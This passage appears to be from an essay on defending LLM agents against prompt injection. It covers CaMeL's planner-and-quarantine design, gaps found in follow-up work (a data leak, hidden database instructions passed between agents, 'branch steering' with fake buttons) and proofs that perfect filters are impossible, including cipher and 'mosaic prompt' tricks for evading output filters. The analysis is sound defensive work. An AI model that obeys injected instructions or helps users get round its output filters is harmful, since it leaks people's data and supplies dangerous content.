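*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a version of Willison's dual-LLM pattern. Suppose a doctor asks the hospital's agent to summarise a referral letter and send the summary to Dr Khan.

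1. A *privileged* model sees the doctor's request and the descriptions of the available tools, but not the letter. It writes a short Python program that fetches the letter, has it summarised and sends the result to Dr Khan.
2. Separate software runs the program. It stores the letter in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the letter and writes the summary.
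4. The software keeps track of where each piece of data came from. Before each use of a tool, it checks the hospital's policies, such as a rule that patient data may go only to staff.

Suppose the letter contains a hidden instruction to send the patient's full record to a stranger. The quarantined model may well follow the instruction, but it can only write a strange summary. The program has no step that fetches the record, and nothing in the letter can add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property *control-flow integrity*. Untrusted data can influence which branch of the program runs, but the privileged model has already written all the branches.

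The adaptive attackers in the retests succeeded by rewording an injection until a model or detector accepted it. Rewording doesn't help here, because the guarantee doesn't depend on recognising the attack. This is probably the best example of a defence that closes much of an entry for language models, but the letter can still make the summary false. A summary that leaves out an allergy could harm the patient without breaking any rule about where data may go.

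The number of tasks CaMeL completes depends heavily on its policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection against agents. Keeping the planner away from untrusted data therefore reduces utility much less, at least on these tasks, than also controlling where the data goes. *ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter, because the privileged model has to write whole programs.

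### Gaps that follow-up work found in CaMeL

Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no mathematical proof comparable to theirs that its data tracking is sound, and they found a leak in it. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the program changes it in a way that depends on secret data. But a program can skip the change for customers with a high balance. The variable then keeps its old value and its public label, and an email that depends on it reveals that the balance is high. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that features of Python make strong guarantees about data flow difficult.

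It isn't clear that an outsider could use this leak, because the privileged model would have to write the leaky program, and a hidden instruction shouldn't be able to make it do so. The leak is better evidence of an error in the guarantee than that CaMeL is easy to attack.

Garby and colleagues built a language for agents with a computer-checked security proof. On the banking tasks, their agent did about as well as CaMeL without policy checks and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two successful attacks suggest that a theorem and a benchmark may define failure differently.

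Peters-Gill and colleagues found a more practical gap that appears when one agent delegates work to another. They set up three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to also send the data to an outside email address. The first agent read the database safely, and the coordinating agent had the results summarised without reading them. But the coordinating agent then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the hidden instruction and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

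They fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data between agents separately. On a benchmark with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the fix. An attacker who knows about the handover can target it, as the researchers did, so the gap is more serious than the 0.2% rate makes it look. The fix also made the agents complete fewer tasks, though the loss was modest for the strongest models.

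Another follow-up, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The plan has to include branches for different things the agent might see. An attacker can't add a step, but can show a fake button that makes the agent choose a dangerous branch already in the plan. The paper calls this *branch steering*.

Branch steering looks like a new technique that exists because of a defence. An attacker who could simply give an unprotected agent a command would have less reason to study the branches of its plan. A sub-technique would be justified, because an engineer who took ATLAS's entry for AI Agent Clickbait seriously might have thought of fake buttons, but probably not of checking every branch of the plan for steps that would be dangerous at the wrong moment.

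By October 2026 there was also a defence against branch steering. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents COBRA, which checks the requests an agent sends to websites and tools. It leaves open several questions, including how to judge the meaning of free text in a permitted request and how to protect applications whose actions don't pass through COBRA. In less than a year, the researchers who extended CaMeL had identified a way around it and others had built a partial defence. All of this work appeared in research papers, so it shows that a strong design can have further weaknesses, but not that criminals are looking for them.

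### Detectors that cannot be perfect

When engineers can't remove what an attack needs, they have to detect the attack, and for some attacks a perfect detector is impossible. In *Computer Viruses* (1987), Fred Cohen gave the classic argument that this is true of computer viruses.

1. Suppose someone has a detector $D$ that examines any program, always finishes, and always correctly answers "virus" or "harmless". A virus here is a program that spreads by copying itself into other programs.
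2. Write a program $P$ that begins by running $D$ on $P$'s own code.
3. If $D$ answers "virus", $P$ stops and does nothing. If $D$ answers "harmless", $P$ spreads.

So

$$P \text{ spreads} \iff D(P) = \text{“harmless”},$$

and $D$ is wrong about $P$ either way. The detector we supposed cannot exist. Its maker could add $P$ as a special case, but this would produce a new detector $D'$, and the same method would give a program that $D'$ gets wrong.

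The argument rules out only a detector that never misses a virus and never flags a harmless program. A company that blocks every program it hasn't approved will block any viruses among them, along with many harmless programs. It can also stop programs from changing each other, and then $P$ can't spread, regardless of $D$'s output.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) extend this kind of reasoning to filters that judge a language model's output by its meaning. They begin with Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it behaves in a given way, if some programs do and others don't. A filter that must block all malicious code and allow all other code will therefore make mistakes. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but checking what arbitrary programs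 do remains very hard in practice.

Their second argument doesn't depend on unlimited memory. Suppose a user asks a model to encrypt its answer with a cipher that the user can reverse. If the filter should block the original answer, it should also block the encrypted one, because the user gets the same information from both. But a filter that checks only the output has no information about which cipher the user chose. For any harmless text, some cipher turns a forbidden text into it, so the filter must block everything or allow everything.

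The practical danger is smaller than this conclusion suggests. If a user's cipher turns "The weather is fine today" into a long set of instructions for making a weapon, the cipher must already contain those instructions, so the user learns nothing from the model. Ordinary ciphers are a real problem, but their output usually looks strange, and a strict filter can block it, though with some false alarms. The argument also assumes that the model can encrypt accurately, and it applies only to filters that look at the output alone. Anthropic's exchange classifier reads the prompt as well, so it can detect a request for encryption.

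Reading both doesn't remove the problem that Glukhov and colleagues call *mosaic prompts*. A user who wants ransomware can ask in one conversation for a function that encrypts files, ask in others for other harmless-looking parts, and then put them together. In an extreme version, the filter allows only two answers, and the user asks for one bit of a forbidden text at a time. At 8 bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 queries. This would work only if the model cooperated every time and nobody noticed.

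The defender can escape these results by restricting the system. Glukhov and colleagues describe a model that accepts only approved prompts and gives only approved answers. The defender could in principle check every combination in advance, but there may be far too many, and the model would be much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues also recommend limiting what untrusted users and data can reach, which is close to what CaMeL does.

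These proofs concern how well anyone can recognise instances of a listed threat, and none of them shows that the list must keep getting new entries. Every program that Cohen's method produces is either a virus or a harmless program that looks like one to the detector, and the single entry "virus" covers the harmful ones. The proofs also don't separate attacks from natural failures, since Rice's theorem means that no program can find every accidental bug in other people's code either. Attackers do make the problem worse in practice, because they look for the cases that a detector gets wrong.

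### Closing one entry and closing the list

An engineer can close an entry by showing that every attack it covers fails under a stated threat model. Write $T_e$ for the attacks that fall under entry $e$ and that the threat model allows. The entry is closed if

$$\forall a \in T_e : a \text{ fails}.$$

Doing this for every entry would be a remarkable achievement, but it wouldn't complete the list. Someone might still find an attack that no entry covers, or one that the threat model excludes but a real attacker can carry out.

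Closing an entry can make the list longer, because the conditions of the guarantee need their own rows. If the hospital installs CaMeL, it can rate injected commands as very unlikely to work. It should then add a row for untrusted text that reaches another agent as an instruction, and another for a false summary that a doctor relies on. It should also keep the original row, because the guarantee holds only while the design stays the same. If a programmer later let the privileged model read letters, perhaps to improve its plans, the old attack would work again.

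A small enough system can come close to having a finished list. Suppose the hospital uses a model that takes 16 yes-or-no answers from a questionnaire and recommends whether to order a scan. There are only 65,536 possible inputs, so the hospital could check the model's recommendation for every one against a doctor's rules. If the model never changes and an attacker can only choose the answers, every input the attacker could try has already been checked. But a patient can still lie on the questionnaire, and someone with access to the computer can replace the model.

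The hospital can decide which of these attackers to consider and leave the system unchanged until the next review. MITRE and OWASP can't set these limits for ATLAS or the top tens, because their readers will use the lists for systems that don't exist yet and attackers with kinds of access nobody has described.
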